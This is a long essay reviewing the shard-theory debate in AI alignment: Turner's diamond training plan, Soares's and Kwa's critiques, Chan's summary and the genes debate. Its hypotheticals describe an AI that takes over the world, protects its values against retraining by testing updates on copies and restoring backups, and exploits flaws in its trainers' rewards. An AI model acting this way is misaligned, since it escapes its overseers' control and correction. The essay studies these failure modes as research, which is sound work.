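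Another July commenter had suggested a more relevant test, looking for genetic changes with isolated effects. If a gene altered how its carriers think about seeking power, and had no other effect observable without a brain scan, that would suggest that genes have fine control over that concept. Miller reported roughly the opposite pattern, in which thousands of variants each have a tiny effect and each gene influences many traits. This favours Turner slightly at most, because many genes acting together might still have a specific effect, and many physical traits that nobody thinks are learned, such as height, show the same pattern.

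### Byrnes on learning after childhood

Miller argued that if genes only set up a reward system before birth, their influence should fade as experience accumulates, yet the heritability of intelligence rises with age. Pope replied that the reward system keeps acting throughout life. He noted that a newly initialized AI agent behaves randomly, and that its reward function affects its behaviour more and more as training continues.

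Byrnes (2023) developed this answer in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*. He accepts that genes predict a good deal of adult personality and that ordinary differences in parenting matter little. He also believes that people learn their goals and preferences by reinforcement during life. These beliefs seem to conflict only if one assumes that people stop learning when they grow up or that parents control a child's rewards, and Byrnes rejects both assumptions.

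People try out many ways of living as they move house, change jobs and fall in love, and they tend to keep those that suit their inborn rewards. Two people with similar reward systems may therefore become more alike as they gain more choices. He points out that American opinion on gay marriage changed enormously among people who were already adults, though he grants that accents and some childhood phobias persist.

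Parents can praise a child only a few times a day, and they often miss what the child is thinking. If a child finds defiant thoughts rewarding in themselves, that reward may come 3,000 times a day, always in response to a defiant thought. A commenter added that inheritance can work even less directly, since someone born small and weak has more reason to fear aggressive people and may learn to be more anxious.

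Byrnes's argument removes the supposed contradiction, but it doesn't explain how an abstract value becomes heritable. He says nobody knows what kind of inborn reward would make defiant thoughts pleasant. Defiance is also an abstract idea with no fixed location in the brain, so any answer has to overcome Turner's obstacle.

### Salt, newborns and conditioning

A reader of the September post raised two observations about animals that bear more directly on the mechanism: hormones during pregnancy rewire a mother's brain so that she grooms and looks after her young as soon as she gives birth, though she has never done so before, and salt-starved rats are drawn to signals that predict extremely salty water. A commenter, evidently one of the authors, replied that theories with more hardwiring predict both results more strongly, and that a version of shard theory with only reinforcement and predictive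 learning "loses points" on them.

The concession was right, because a first-time mother has no history of reward for grooming her young. And if the rats had found the water unpleasant whenever they tasted it, they would have learned from past reward to avoid the signal.

Neither case refutes the July argument about genes, though. Newborns have smells and cries that inborn circuits can detect. In the rats, one of Byrnes's Thought Assessors could learn that the signal predicts a salty taste, and hardwired circuitry that tracks the body's need for salt could then make the thought of the signal attractive without having a concept of it. But on this account, what the rat wants depends on its present bodily state and a prediction, whereas the juice shard grew out of past rewards. The salt case is therefore a problem for the September post's picture of how values form.

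When Chan summarized shard theory in December 2022, he said he couldn't vouch for its neuroscience or psychology and invited experts to comment. Eighteen months later, a writer posting as ErisApprentice took up the invitation in *Shard Theory - is it true for humans?* (2024). ErisApprentice found that the theory's emphasis on context resembles conditioning, the kind of learning Ivan Pavlov observed when his dogs began to salivate at the footsteps of the assistant who fed them, but that the theory leaves out top-down influences, which may make value learning less local in the brain.

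A person who hears that a brand of juice is contaminated can immediately stop wanting it in every setting, without having tasted any bad juice. A reader of the September post had complained that it neglected people's general ability to think, and the review offers some psychological evidence for that complaint. The resemblance to conditioning supports the theory less, because psychologists could already explain conditioning without shards.

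### What the critics changed

The exchange with Miller improved the explanation of the theory more than the theory itself. Pope said he and Turner should have been clearer that they weren't defending a blank slate. He also cited Byrnes's assessors as a way for genes to have "pointers" into the learned world model. This is much closer to what the July critics had proposed than the word "inaccessible" suggests. Another commenter, evidently Turner, replied that local randomness wasn't essential to the analysis of how shards form, but that if local randomness turned out to be false, he would wonder what other complicated solutions evolution had found and would trust that analysis less.

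Byrnes disputed the word "crude" in the September post's description of inborn rewards. He guessed that describing them fully would take thousands of lines of code, against millions or billions for everything an adult likes. A reward system of that size could include many specialized detectors. Turner's argument makes an exact inborn detector for thoughts of death unlikely, but it doesn't establish how many other detectors there are or that the inborn part of human values is simple.

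Miller thanked both authors and narrowed his criticism. He now said the theory's main fault was that it ignored function, meaning the problems of survival and reproduction that a behaviour evolved to solve. Lungs need oxygen in the air to grow properly, he wrote, but nobody says they learn their structure from the atmosphere. He feared that calling a behaviour "learned" discourages people from asking what it is for, much as Lehrman had feared that calling it "innate" discourages them from asking how it develops. The worry had some basis, since one author had written in September that they hadn't read much evolutionary psychology but expected to find most of it implausible because of information inaccessibility.

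Both of Turner's dated changes to his estimate came before Miller's critique. The only increase came from talking with Ngo. A later review of the July essay repeated the objection about older bodily control systems, and Turner agreed that he should have discussed them more. But he didn't accept that these systems give genes access to abstract concepts. He asked the reviewer for evidence, and the thread shows no answer.

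## The diamond training plan and the problem of reflection

The September 2022 post put off discussing AI. *The Shard Theory Alignment Scheme*, Team Shard's plan for language models, gave few details and left the rest of the alignment problem to researchers who would use the resulting model. Critics therefore had little to attack beyond a general hope that a process like human upbringing would give a machine decent values.

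In October 2022 Turner published shard theory's most concrete public proposal, *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*. It tells a story about one AI, from its first training data to its takeover of the world. Turner later explained that he wrote it because someone commenting privately on a draft of another essay had noticed that he was more specific about the faults of outer and inner alignment than about any alternative.

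### The problem as MIRI posed it

Researchers at MIRI had devised the diamond maximizer problem as an exercise in designing an AI that definitely optimizes for the amount of diamond in the world. Diamond is much easier to define than human welfare, so nobody has to settle what people value. The solver may also assume unrealistic conditions, such as unlimited computing power. Nate Soares of MIRI justified the exercise by saying that anyone who could solve even this idealized version would have learned something important about how to point a mind at any target.

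Turner changed the task to training an AI that makes a lot of diamonds but may want other things too. It could even kill everyone and still meet the goal, because the story was only about whether training can produce a chosen value. In December he added a note that he wasn't trying to build a maximizer, which he considered extremely hard and "anti-natural". He also warned that many of his details would turn out to be wrong, and said he didn't expect advanced AI to arise this way.

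### From a robot to a reflective agent

In training, a large network first learns to predict several kinds of data and so acquires concepts, including that of diamond. It then learns to control a robot body by imitating people, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the robot gets reward for approaching a diamond, and the policy gradient strengthens the computations that led it there. Turner expected the easiest change to the network to be something like "if there is a diamond nearby, go to it", because the network already has the concept of a diamond. But a robot that goes to anything shiny would earn the same reward, so the trainers put a sapphire, five chairs or a white shiny object in the diamond's place and penalize the robot for approaching. The robot knows nothing about its training yet, so it can't fake its preferences.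 An occasional mistaken reward does little harm, because Turner wanted a strong diamond shard and didn't mind weaker shards alongside it.

The trainers then offer the robot gambles. It gets a negative reward for taking two diamonds for certain and a positive reward for taking a 50 percent chance of five. The gamble is worth 2.5 diamonds on average, so the robot learns to want more diamonds and not just some.

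The robot then trains on harder tasks, such as mazes and chess, each with a diamond at the end. Mazes strengthen a maze-solving shard and chess strengthens a chess shard, but every task strengthens the diamond shard, so Turner expected it to dominate. He also expected the robot to keep its human-like concept of diamond as it got smarter. That concept would already be guiding successful decisions, so reward would keep strengthening it, and a less human-like concept would be unlikely to replace it. The robot would also come to value power and winning games and, more weakly, reward and human approval.

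The robot keeps learning to predict what will happen, so it eventually has to predict its own behavior. Turner compared this to someone who wants pretzels only when a bag is nearby. Unless they know this about themselves, they will wrongly predict that they can walk past the bag without eating any. Once the robot understands how training changes it, it can foresee that some updates would make it care less about diamonds and so lead to fewer diamonds. It guards against those updates by testing changes on copies of itself and restoring a backup if its values drift. Turner thought an AI would be better placed than people to solve this problem, since it could read its own code and inspect its network.

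The last step is what he called a values handshake. Suppose one shard makes the robot go to look at a nearby diamond, so it misses a brief chance to acquire a hundred more elsewhere. If the robot gets the hundred first and looks at the nearby one afterwards, both that shard and the shard for acquiring diamonds do better. By removing conflicts like this, the robot settles on a single utility function. The function still includes power, games and being near diamonds, but it gives the most weight to acquiring diamonds.

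Turner listed five open questions:

- whether shard theory is broadly right about AI
- how to make sure the network forms the right concept of diamond
- how to make sure a diamond shard forms
- how to make that shard generalize and connect to the agent's model of itself, so that other shards don't remove it
- how to stop the agent's values from failing when its picture of itself changes, for example when it discovers that it is running on a server farm and isn't a single robot

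Turner thought researchers could use existing models to study how the concept and the shard form, because both form early in training. Pope had shown him *Let's Agree to Agree*, a study which found that different image-recognition networks learn examples in a similar order, and that stronger networks go on to learn more. This gives some reason to think that small models can help researchers understand the early training of large ones, though classifying images is very different from acquiring values. For the questions about reflection, Turner mostly proposed more theory and thought.

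### What the rewards would teach

Turner invited readers to link to any known flaw that would make the plan fail. If there wasn't one, he wrote, the field had given up on simple rewards too quickly. One reader called the plan "quite deeply confused" and thought it overestimated how natural the concept of diamond is, but had no time to write a full response.

Another reader agreed with most of the steps but claimed the plan had a fatal flaw. People make mistakes when they hand out rewards, and the trainers may sometimes reward the robot for approaching a convincing fake. In those cases, a shard that tracks what the trainers will reward would lead the robot to the reward, while a diamond shard would not. Training should therefore favour the shard that tracks what the trainers will reward.

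The reply, evidently from Pope, was that learners rarely work out where their rewards come from. People have to read neuroscience to learn about their own reward circuitry, because noticing what they enjoy doesn't reveal it. The critic answered that the robot wouldn't need to understand the trainers, since it could exploit simple patterns in their mistakes, as the robot hand did when it moved in front of the camera. Pope accepted that something like this happens but expected many shards to form, each with a slightly different idea of a diamond. The robot might prefer polished stones to giant slabs, for instance, because people do.

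The critic didn't find this reassuring, and expected a shard's influence to grow exponentially with the number of cases it predicts correctly. If each extra correct case doubled its influence, 20 mistakes in 1,000 rewards would give the shard that exploits them about a million times the influence of the diamond shard. Turner objected that a reward update isn't a prediction. If influence grew by a fixed amount with each success, a shard that got 1,000 cases right would be only about 2 percent stronger than one that got 980 right. Whether the flaw is fatal or trivial therefore depends on how influence grows, which neither side had measured, although a modest experiment could probably settle it.

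The same reader noticed a simpler defect. The plan rewards the robot for approaching diamonds, but arguably never for creating more diamond. The robot might never think of making diamonds, or might even come to dislike diamonds that are far away. The reader suggested rewarding the robot for causing more diamond to exist, which seems like a sensible fix. The reader found the problem by asking what an agent that maximizes its reward would do, a way of thinking Turner had criticized in July. This approach is evidently useful for finding mistakes in a reward scheme, even if it is a poor way to predict how trained agents behave.

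A third reader questioned the plan's reliance on order. The robot has to learn to want diamonds early, and that value has to shape everything it learns later. But as networks get larger, each update changes them less, which may weaken the influence of early learning. Gradient descent might also strengthen every shard that would have helped, not just the one in control. To the reader, it seemed too good to be true that the quirks separating real training from ideal learning would be exactly what alignment needs. Turner replied that this was no reason for the plan to fail, since some people have the same useful properties because of how they learn. His logic is right, but an example from human development can't show whether the effect exists in very large networks, which the reader had also asked.

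### Soares's four arguments

Soares replied on 13 October in *Contra shard theory, in the context of the diamond maximizer problem*. He praised the plan for being concrete and said he would only sketch his objections.

He argued that training on diamonds doesn't produce a general intelligence. If the tasks stay simple, he said, the result is an unintelligent robot that steers towards diamonds. If they require thought, the rewards will also strengthen goals unrelated to diamonds, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Turner replied that his curriculum did require thought and that he was happy for the AI to have some such values. He also suggested how the training might take the AI beyond human ability. Simple statistical formulas often beat experts, apparently because experts know which facts matter but weigh them badly. Reinforcement learning might similarly find better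 ways to combine skills the network had copied from people. Turner conceded that his method would need a great deal of experience. Developers have since made language models more capable by adding reinforcement learning to pretraining, so the objection that such training doesn't produce general intelligence looks weaker now than it did in 2022.

Soares also expected that, unless the trainers were very careful, the robot would acquire slightly wrong goals, such as ones concerning glittering things, stones cut in a particular style, or being close to diamonds. Turner asked why these would replace a diamond shard rather than form alongside it. He agreed that this was one of the main ways the plan could fail, but thought simple changes to the training would probably fix it. He added that researchers who learn how to form the right concept have finished that part of the work, whereas those who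 take the usual approach of improving a reward model can expect a clever AI to find another way to cheat it. The reader's point about approaching diamonds shows that Soares's worry was justified, and the ease of the repair gives Turner some support.

The third argument was about reflection, and the later debate mostly returned to it. Soares claimed that even a real diamond shard might not survive once the AI began to think about itself, because the outcome depends on how the AI resolves conflicts among its values. For example, most people couldn't kill a hundred thousand others one at a time, but someone can drop a nuclear bomb. A person who notices this might decide to care about people they can't see, or to care less about the ones they can. The stronger feeling doesn't always win, either. Someone may love mocking a rival group and feel only slightly uneasy about it, yet the unease may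 survive reflection while the enjoyment doesn't.

Turner pointed to his sections on value drift and the handshake. He argued that an AI that decides mainly on the basis of diamonds will reject any new utility function that leads to fewer diamonds. He thought a person's enjoyment of mockery was vulnerable because it conflicts directly with other strong values, such as kindness, that the person endorses on reflection. By contrast, a shard for making diamonds and a shard for making staples would compete only for materials, which they could divide. He admitted that the process seemed sensitive, and he called for "a mathematical theory of value coalitions".

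Soares's last argument was that even if the plan succeeded, researchers wouldn't learn what the original problem was supposed to teach them. He thought an AI that makes a decent amount of diamond among other things would be some progress, but wouldn't show that anyone knows how to aim a mind. Turner replied that he hadn't claimed to solve the original problem, and that MIRI had been wrong to choose it. He thought assuming unlimited computing power encourages people to imagine an AI that searches every possible plan, a design he considered basically impossible to align. He compared his plan to the advice to use deep learning for computer vision, which is good advice even though nobody who gives it can say how the trained network will recognize a face.

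In this part of the exchange, the two sides were largely assessing different things, a recipe and a piece of understanding. The comparison with vision works for the recipe, except that engineers can test a vision system on new photographs and retrain it when it fails. They couldn't do that with Turner's AI once it took over the world. *What I mean by "alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all"*, a later post that explains the diamond problem again, also corrects a possible misreading of Soares's side. According to the post, the first powerful AI probably won't have one clean objective. It will be "a terrible spaghetti-code mess" that sorts itself out in ways its makers can't predict. Shard theorists also expect a mess at the start, so the disagreement is about whether anyone can predict how it gets sorted out.

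### A conflict that can go either way

Suppose the robot must decide whether to stay with its hoard of diamonds or leave for good to run a distant diamond factory. It has one shard for staying near diamonds, which bids 5 for staying when the hoard is in view and 1 when it isn't. Another shard, for making diamonds, always bids 3 for leaving. Assume also that the robot can't copy itself. If it could, one copy could stay and the other could go, which is the kind of bargain Turner had in mind.

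The robot stays when it is in the storeroom, because 5 is greater than 3, but prepares to leave when it is in an empty office, because 3 is greater than 1. If nothing changes, it will keep planning its departure in the office and abandoning the plan in the storeroom. A reflective robot would notice this and want a fixed rule.

The robot becomes a hoarder if it chooses the rule in the storeroom and a manufacturer if it chooses in the office. It might instead average the bids over the time it spends in each place. If it spends 60 percent of its time in the storeroom, the average bid for staying is 3.4, which is higher than the bid of 3 for leaving, so it stays. At 40 percent the average is 2.6, so it leaves. None of these procedures is obviously wrong, and the robot will judge later changes by whichever rule it adopts. Its wish to preserve its values doesn't determine which rule to choose,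 because both shards bid against their own removal.

Turner's story has an answer for this robot. He expected the gambles to make the diamond-acquiring shard strong and active in most situations, probably including when the robot reflects. Much depends on that expectation, because training can make a shard determine every decision the trainers observe without making it determine which values the robot keeps.

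One commenter on Soares's post suggested treating reflection as just another context. The trainers could make the robot reflect and reward it when it concluded in favour of diamonds. That might help early on, while the robot still reports its conclusions honestly. Another commenter thought the shards most closely tied to planning would have an advantage, because they would be doing the reflecting. A wish to do science or gain power might then survive, while the rest of the mind came to treat the wish for diamonds as an urge to be managed, like a craving for ice cream.

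According to Turner's reasoning, as Larsen restates it in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, shards have an incentive to prevent their own removal, so stability should happen by default. As a counterexample, Larsen says that many philosophically inclined teenagers reason their way into nihilism, even though their existing values had an incentive to prevent it. He adds that this phase soon ends. The example therefore counts against the idea that values always protect themselves, but leaves open the possibility that they recover.

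Turner's essay argued that the robot wouldn't look for a fake that sets off its concept of diamond, just as someone who values their friends wouldn't choose to daydream about them instead of seeing them. A commenter asked how searching for such a fake differs from thinking very hard about what to do, since someone who considers enough plans will eventually find one that appeals to their values for bad reasons. If they consider every possible plan, the two seem to become the same. Turner said he was confident that they don't, and that he was writing more posts to explain why. He later argued that intelligent agents want to avoid being fooled in this way. That is plausible, but an agent that wants to avoid a mistake may still fail to recognize it.

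The June 2026 post *Shard narcissism as delusion of unembededness* gives a human example of the conflict. Someone wants a long-term relationship but spends their rare free evenings on dates that mostly satisfy a wish for sex. The post suggests there may be no fact about which of these they really want, and that reflection could turn them into different coherent people. Most of the post is about the historian Christopher Lasch's idea of narcissism as a refusal to accept limits. It restates Soares's worry well but adds no argument about which outcome reflection will produce.

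### Kwa's list and the post about magic

In September, before the diamond plan appeared, Thomas Kwa had identified reflection as the weak point. Soares had told Udell he would become interested once shard theorists could say what had to be true about the world for their approach to work. Kwa and Udell spent an hour listing difficulties, which Kwa wrote up as *Failure modes in a shard theory alignment plan*.

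In the plan they examined, researchers first learn how schedules of reward affect behaviour in present-day models. They then use this to give a powerful model shards for corrigibility (willingness to let people modify it), and scale the model up to superintelligence while its values settle. Kwa and Udell listed around twenty requirements. For example, the relationship between reward and behaviour must be simple enough to learn, and it must still hold in stronger models. Shards must also finish bargaining before the AI starts on what Kwa called "alien philosophical reflection". Even if the plan succeeds, the AI could be useless. If too many shards veto anything that might work against people, a very capable AI may find hardly any action it is willing to carry out.

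Kwa denied that shard theory had dissolved the problem of inner alignment, since rewarding behaviour still can't guarantee the right motive. He worried more about the last step. Shard theorists found the human example encouraging, but human values don't seem to settle by negotiation alone. Kwa had come to care about animal suffering partly because his culture admired it, partly through an abstract comparison with human suffering, and partly by going vegan for a month and deciding that his moral intuitions had improved. This wasn't simply a matter of an "animal suffering is bad" shard prevailing in negotiation with other shards. He added that a corrigibility shard could fail because the situations that activated it no longer occur, or because other shards keep getting smarter and it doesn't.

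One of Kwa's conclusions was that these problems weren't clearly easier than outer and inner alignment. The person who replied, evidently Turner, strongly disagreed. He thought the outer/inner division worked against the way minds naturally form, and promised an essay on the subject. Kwa then qualified his claim, saying it assumed the division was as valid as Hubinger believed. This qualification affected only the comparison, and nobody in the thread answered his point about how human values settle.

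Another critique, *Shard theory alignment has important, often-overlooked free parameters*, appeared on 20 January 2023 under a different title. Its web address still reads "shard theory alignment requires magic", and its text still uses "magic" to mean steps that nobody yet knows how to do. Turner downvoted the post because he thought most people would read the original title as a claim that shard theory needed miracles. He suggested a title about free parameters and, with ChatGPT's help, several others. The author at first preferred to accept the downvote, but later changed the title and said they had "caved to peer pressure".

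The author of the critique argued that teaching an AI human values involves choices that the diamond story makes look easy. Someone has to choose the tasks and rewards. If the tasks are too simple, the AI can succeed without any concept of people. If they're too hard, it may learn a poor substitute. The author gave the example of teaching someone chess by having them play a very strong program and rewarding them for each piece they capture. They would learn to trade pieces and lose. Someone also has to decide whether the AI should be kind to individuals or to groups, and over what period. Timing matters too, because an AI that becomes reflective too early will lock in crude goals, and one that becomes reflective too late may already have learned to exploit flaws in its rewards.

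Turner replied, largely correctly, that he had already made most of these points himself. In July 2022 he had proposed studying how different training tasks affect what an agent learns, and he had listed many of the same questions in the diamond essay and in his answer to Soares. The critique added the question of how anyone would become confident in the answers. Turner thought it quite plausible that value formation is robust enough for the obvious choices to work. When the critique's author asked how we would learn that, Turner answered that shard theory alignment might in fact need no more work, even if nobody is entitled to be sure of it.

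The author accepted the distinction but answered that a method has to be robust to the mistakes people are likely to make, and that people who think about the problem in the wrong terms will make many. I find this more persuasive. What Turner describes is possible, but a developer can't responsibly act on it without evidence, and gathering that evidence is the work the author was asking for.

Another commenter, a self-described big fan of shard theory alignment, thought almost any human-friendly values would be enough to prevent extinction. They also doubted that reflection locks values in, since they reflected on their own values and still changed their mind. The author replied that what happens by default in a person needn't happen by default in an AI. The author used "lock-in" to mean what makes someone avoid heroin because they know how strongly it would act on their reward system. If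 training doesn't produce lock-in at the right time, the AI may slide towards maximizing the reward as written.

### From shards to a coherent agent

The reader who asked about fakes had also complained of "a big hole in the middle" of shard theory. In Turner's story, a shard starts as a rule for walking towards diamonds, but by the end shards have goals and negotiate with one another. Alignment researchers had assumed that an AI would start as a crude set of rules and end as a highly rational agent, without explaining how it would change from one to the other. The reader thought shard theory left the same change unexplained on a smaller scale, in the shards inside the agent.

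Turner thought the gap was smaller than that, since the September post describes how the baby's reflexes develop into simple planning, but he agreed that it was "substantial". He said that an applicant to work with him at MATS had proposed a way to study how negotiation among values turns out, and that he was privately drafting pseudocode for how a shard-based agent might plan and reflect.

Richard Ngo made a similar criticism more bluntly in a LessWrong shortform thread that was drawing replies in March 2024. He thought shard theory was neither a theory nor a hypothesis, and that it mostly restated the common assumption that a neural network is a set of heuristics. He saw a useful related idea in Marvin Minsky's *Society of Mind*, that simple heuristics combine into larger units, which combine again and become more like agents at each level. Ngo complained that shard theorists were so determined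 to deny that AIs are rational maximizers that they ignored how a rational agent could emerge from a collection of shards.

Ngo calls his own account of the process value systematization. Someone may begin with separate moral feelings, such as concern for a friend in pain or anger at a cruel boss, and on reflection come to see them all as cases of one principle, that welfare matters. If that principle becomes their main value, they may end up as a utilitarian who overrides some of the feelings that led to it. Systematization can thus let one value absorb or replace the others, whereas the handshake preserves each shard's values and rules out only plans that are worse for every shard. For the robot, a handshake would preserve some concern for being near diamonds, while systematization might reinterpret that concern as a crude form of wanting diamonds to exist.

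Turner answered that he hadn't ignored the question, and pointed to the diamond essay. He also rejected the comparison with the common assumption about heuristics, which he took to mean a group of shallow statistical rules. He said shard theory was about how interlocking rules gradually build up intelligence, and the order in which they form. This distinguishes the two ideas, but it describes what a theory of the process would explain without supplying one. He said he got stuck before he could write more than the introductory material. The pseudocode apparently never became a published model.

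Others had asked for definitions. One commenter argued that without them, no one could tell whether shard theory was right, or even whether it conflicted with other views. To this commenter, its claims seemed compatible with shards being small agents with utility functions, active in particular contexts. The commenter also thought it was a bad sign that the clearest summary had come from outside the group. They wanted more precise terms, but not hundreds of hours of theorem-proving.

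Turner agreed that the theory needed to be more precise, but argued that an informal theory can still make predictions that people can grade. He gave one about a network trained to find cheese in a maze, which he expected would sometimes pursue the cheese and sometimes head for the corner where the cheese had usually been. He had begun the maze project partly to understand more exactly what a shard is, and said it was helping him towards a mechanistic definition. A prediction like this can be used to test whether a network has several context-dependent goals, but not what would happen if the network thought about those goals and tried to reconcile them.

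A commenter also asked Turner whether a shard-based agent would eventually become something like an expected utility maximizer. He thought many would, but considered this a fairly mild claim, because the agent would construct its utility function to serve values it already had. His position is therefore closer to his opponents' than the early posts suggest. Both sides could agree that a powerful AI may end up with a single utility function and still disagree about whether its training would determine which one.

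Another critic asked what would stop such an agent from spending vast resources on shard values that aren't human, or from adopting a disastrous philosophical idea. A shard theorist called these great points and said they were still waiting to hit a problem with the "feel" of a classic alignment difficulty, though the critic had arguably just described one.

### Agents that reason in text

Language models that write out their reasoning offered a new way to look at the question. In 2022, Team Shard hoped to see trained values at work in a model's chain of thought. The LessWrong discussion *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* later asked whether these models supported shard theory.

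The main answer was that shard theory describes current language models fairly well, because they aren't maximizers and don't treat reward as their goal, but the answerer called it "dangerously incomplete" as a guide to future systems. Smarter models might form an accurate concept of reward and start pursuing it, or one group of goals might win a complicated competition and take control. The answerer regarded both as the default result of more intelligence and reflection, and suggested delaying the change as one strategy.

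The person who had asked the question had expected shard theory to stop applying once the shards that plan best took over, and had thought of this as a criticism. But Chan's summary lists the claim that "agentic shards will seize power" as part of the theory. This left the questioner unsure whether shard theory was meant to describe only an intermediate stage or also the agent that comes afterwards. Turner's diamond story covers both, but he never worked out the handshake that connects them.

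Nobody in the thread cited an experiment. Researchers could train a model to have two preferences, each strong in a different setting, and then ask it to write a single rule for its future behaviour. They could vary the setting in which it writes the rule, as with the robot in the storeroom and the office, and check whether it later follows the rule. If the setting determines which preference wins, Soares's worry applies to at least one real system. If the most frequently reinforced preference wins in every setting, Turner's story gains support it has lacked. The model's written reasoning might not reveal its real motives, but the experiment could rely mainly on its later behaviour.

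## Outside appraisals and the charge of renaming old ideas

By late 2022 the theory was spread over so many long posts that outsiders had to work out what it claimed before they could judge it. Lawrence Chan summarized it in "Shard Theory in Nine Theses", published on 19 December for readers who already knew machine learning. Chan wasn't a member of Team Shard and warned that he was probably misrepresenting the theory in places. But a conversation with Thomas Kwa had inspired the summary, Turner had discussed the theory with Chan several times, and Charles Foster had given him substantial feedback.

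Soares, who had published his own critique two months earlier, offered Chan $3,000 in a comment on the summary for explaining the theory clearly. He didn't withdraw any of his objections. He also said he might give between $1,000 and $10,000 for other good summaries of research agendas.

### Chan's nine theses

In brief, Chan's theses were:

1. An agent consists of shards, which grow out of past reinforcement events.
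2. Most shards care about things in the agent's world model, not raw sensations.
3. Shards bid for plans and don't choose actions directly.
4. Trained agents usually don't pursue reward.
5. Shards that behave like agents will eventually take control.
6. An agent's values depend heavily on the order of its experiences and much less on the design of its network.
7. Developers can reliably shape those values by choosing what to reward and when.
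8. A gap between an agent's goals and its reward isn't necessarily bad, so inner alignment needn't be a separate problem.
9. Shard theory describes people well.

Chan accepted the general outlook more readily than the details. He agreed that researchers should describe agents' internals in more detail than the maximizer picture does, that smart agents have world models, and that reward isn't always what they pursue. He borrowed a comparison from Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, in which treating reward as the agent's target is like Newtonian mechanics, which works in most situations, and treating it as a chisel is like general relativity. Chan still expected reward hacking, for the reasons he gave in his exchange with Turner about selection.

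Chan's main doubt about shards was that nobody had defined them precisely, and he didn't know how to find one in a neural network or in himself. A reader replied that the theory matched their own inner life so well that it seemed obvious. Chan answered that almost any agent's behaviour can be divided into small learned habits, even that of a perfect maximizer, so noticing such habits in yourself is weak evidence for the theory. Shard theory differs in claiming that the pieces have different goals, such as getting juice or sweets, and this didn't match his experience. His answer partly addresses Roger's doubt that shards predict anything beyond what any neural network would do, because the claim that the pieces have different goals could be wrong.

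Chan suggested a toy model of how one shard might take control. Each shard has a score, and the agent follows a shard's advice with a probability proportional to e raised to that score. Suppose a planning shard and a reflex both start at 0, so the agent follows each half the time. The planning shard steers the agent away from situations that trigger the reflex, and after that only the planning shard is reinforced. When its score reaches 3, the agent follows it about 95 percent of the time, and at 5 more than 99 percent. Chan expected agents to become more coherent, but thought shards might merge instead of one taking control.

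A reader asked why shards would survive if a real agent formed among them. The reply was that the agent's planning and evaluating systems are themselves made of shards. This explains why shards would survive, but only by defining "shard" so broadly that it includes nearly any learned computation, a definition Chan had called uninformative.

Chan thought it uncontroversial that early experience can affect an agent's final values. For example, a learner that starts with a low reward estimate for every route and always takes the one with the highest current estimate will stick with the first route that gives any reward, and never discover one that gives a hundred times more. He expected existing techniques, such as pretraining and imitating people, to fix most cases like this.

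Chan was less sure that network design matters little. Researchers had trained small networks to do clock arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around after a maximum, and found that the networks combined waves of particular frequencies to get the answer. A transformer used three to five main frequencies, while a simpler design of similar size used up to 50. The frequencies also varied with the random starting point, even when the training data were identical. Chan took this as a sign that predicting and shaping what a network learns would be hard in practice. But all these networks were learning the same task and differed in method, so the results are at most indirect evidence about values.

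He also saw some merit in dropping the division between inner and outer alignment, though he thought the division still helped researchers work on one difficulty at a time. He had the most trouble with the claims about design and shaping, which Turner's diamond plan depends on. Even so, he said the most important part of his assessment was respect for the group's ambition and for how much it had done in a few months.

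Jacy Reese Anthis had already tried to make the theory easier to judge by separating it into a hunch, a question, a theory and an insight. This helps because a hunch may be worth following even if the theory built on it fails. Anthis's question was how the human brain ensures alignment with its values, and how developers could use the answer for AI. A commenter objected that this assumes people have coherent values, when someone with an addiction may take drugs they don't want to take. Anthis replied that being aligned with your values doesn't require satisfying all of them. Another participant, apparently Turner, suggested asking how the genome, in a setting such as modern Western culture, reliably produces influences that lead people to help their family and friends. This question doesn't assume coherent values, and it must have an answer because people do help their family and friends.

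### Two corrections

Chan compared shard theory with three other models of an agent: a single maximizer, a collection of subagents that each maximize something, and Byrnes's model, in which a small hardwired system steers a large learning one. Two readers corrected him, one whose work he had described and one whose work he had overlooked.

Kaj Sotala had modelled the mind as many interacting subagents in a series of LessWrong posts. Chan wrote that shards, unlike subagents, may be inactive most of the time and by default do not plan. Sotala replied that his subagents were often inactive too. In one of his posts, they sent competing bids to a mechanism that chose a winner based partly on past reinforcement and on which subagents had predicted well. Some were "habitual", meaning they mostly carried out strategies that had been rewarded before.

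Another of Sotala's posts described learned rules that control what reaches consciousness. If someone's anger has often led to harm, reward may strengthen a rule that replaces the anger with confusion. Eventually the person seems to have a part that wants them to be confused, even though the rule developed without planning.

Chan agreed that these posts had a lot in common with shard theory and said he should have reviewed them. He had based his idea of subagents on formal models and an essay by John Wentworth. He still found "habitual subagent" an odd phrase, because "agent" suggests a goal. Sotala had also noticed this problem and switched to words like "parts" and "subsystems" later in the series. Chan's oversight shows how easily a reader could think the theory was newer than it was, even with a close precedent on the same website.

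Chan wrote that shard theory allows only rewards, learning algorithms and a few reactions to be hardwired, while Byrnes's model also includes inborn drives such as disgust. Byrnes corrected this comparison, saying he more or less agreed with the claim Chan attributed to shard theory. He divided disgust into an innate part, a part that belongs to the learned world model, and a learned response attached to that model. The learned response interacts with hardwired brainstem circuits that also receive tastes and smells directly, so people can feel disgust without having learned to.

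He was less certain about deference to authority. Ordinary reinforcement could teach a child not to annoy someone stronger, but he suspected that some simple innate reactions also help people form status hierarchies. His model and shard theory therefore agreed more about what is hardwired than Chan had suggested. This is unsurprising, since Pope and Turner had taken one of their premises from him.

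### The charge

Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, apparently wrote the harshest judgment of the theory's originality, in a review of the September 2022 post. He thought most of the post was at least roughly true, but that "almost none of the claims which are true are original". He wrote that others had already described most of it, mainly in work on predictive processing (the theory that the brain works chiefly by predicting its inputs and correcting its errors) and on minds made of several agents. He found most of the new claims confused, such as the argument that genes can't access human values and what he called naive intuitions about reinforcement learning.

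He complained more specifically that the new terms didn't match those in existing research, which made it harder for alignment researchers to find earlier work and for people from other fields to contribute. He suspected that LessWrong encourages this, because an author gets more credit for reinventing an idea under a new name than for pointing to the people who had it first. He did credit the theory with getting its ideas noticed through posts, conversations and votes, and with leading some people in AI companies to think about the mathematical structure of human values.

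The September thread has a small example of the vocabulary problem. A reader pointed out that philosophers would use "desires" for what the post called "values", since you can believe something is good without being motivated to bring it about. The authors' side answered that only motivation matters for alignment, because an AI that believes human flourishing is good but does nothing to promote it has failed. The reader agreed but still thought "values" was ambiguous. The post had defined its term, so nobody was misled for long, but someone looking for the philosophical literature would need to search for "desires".

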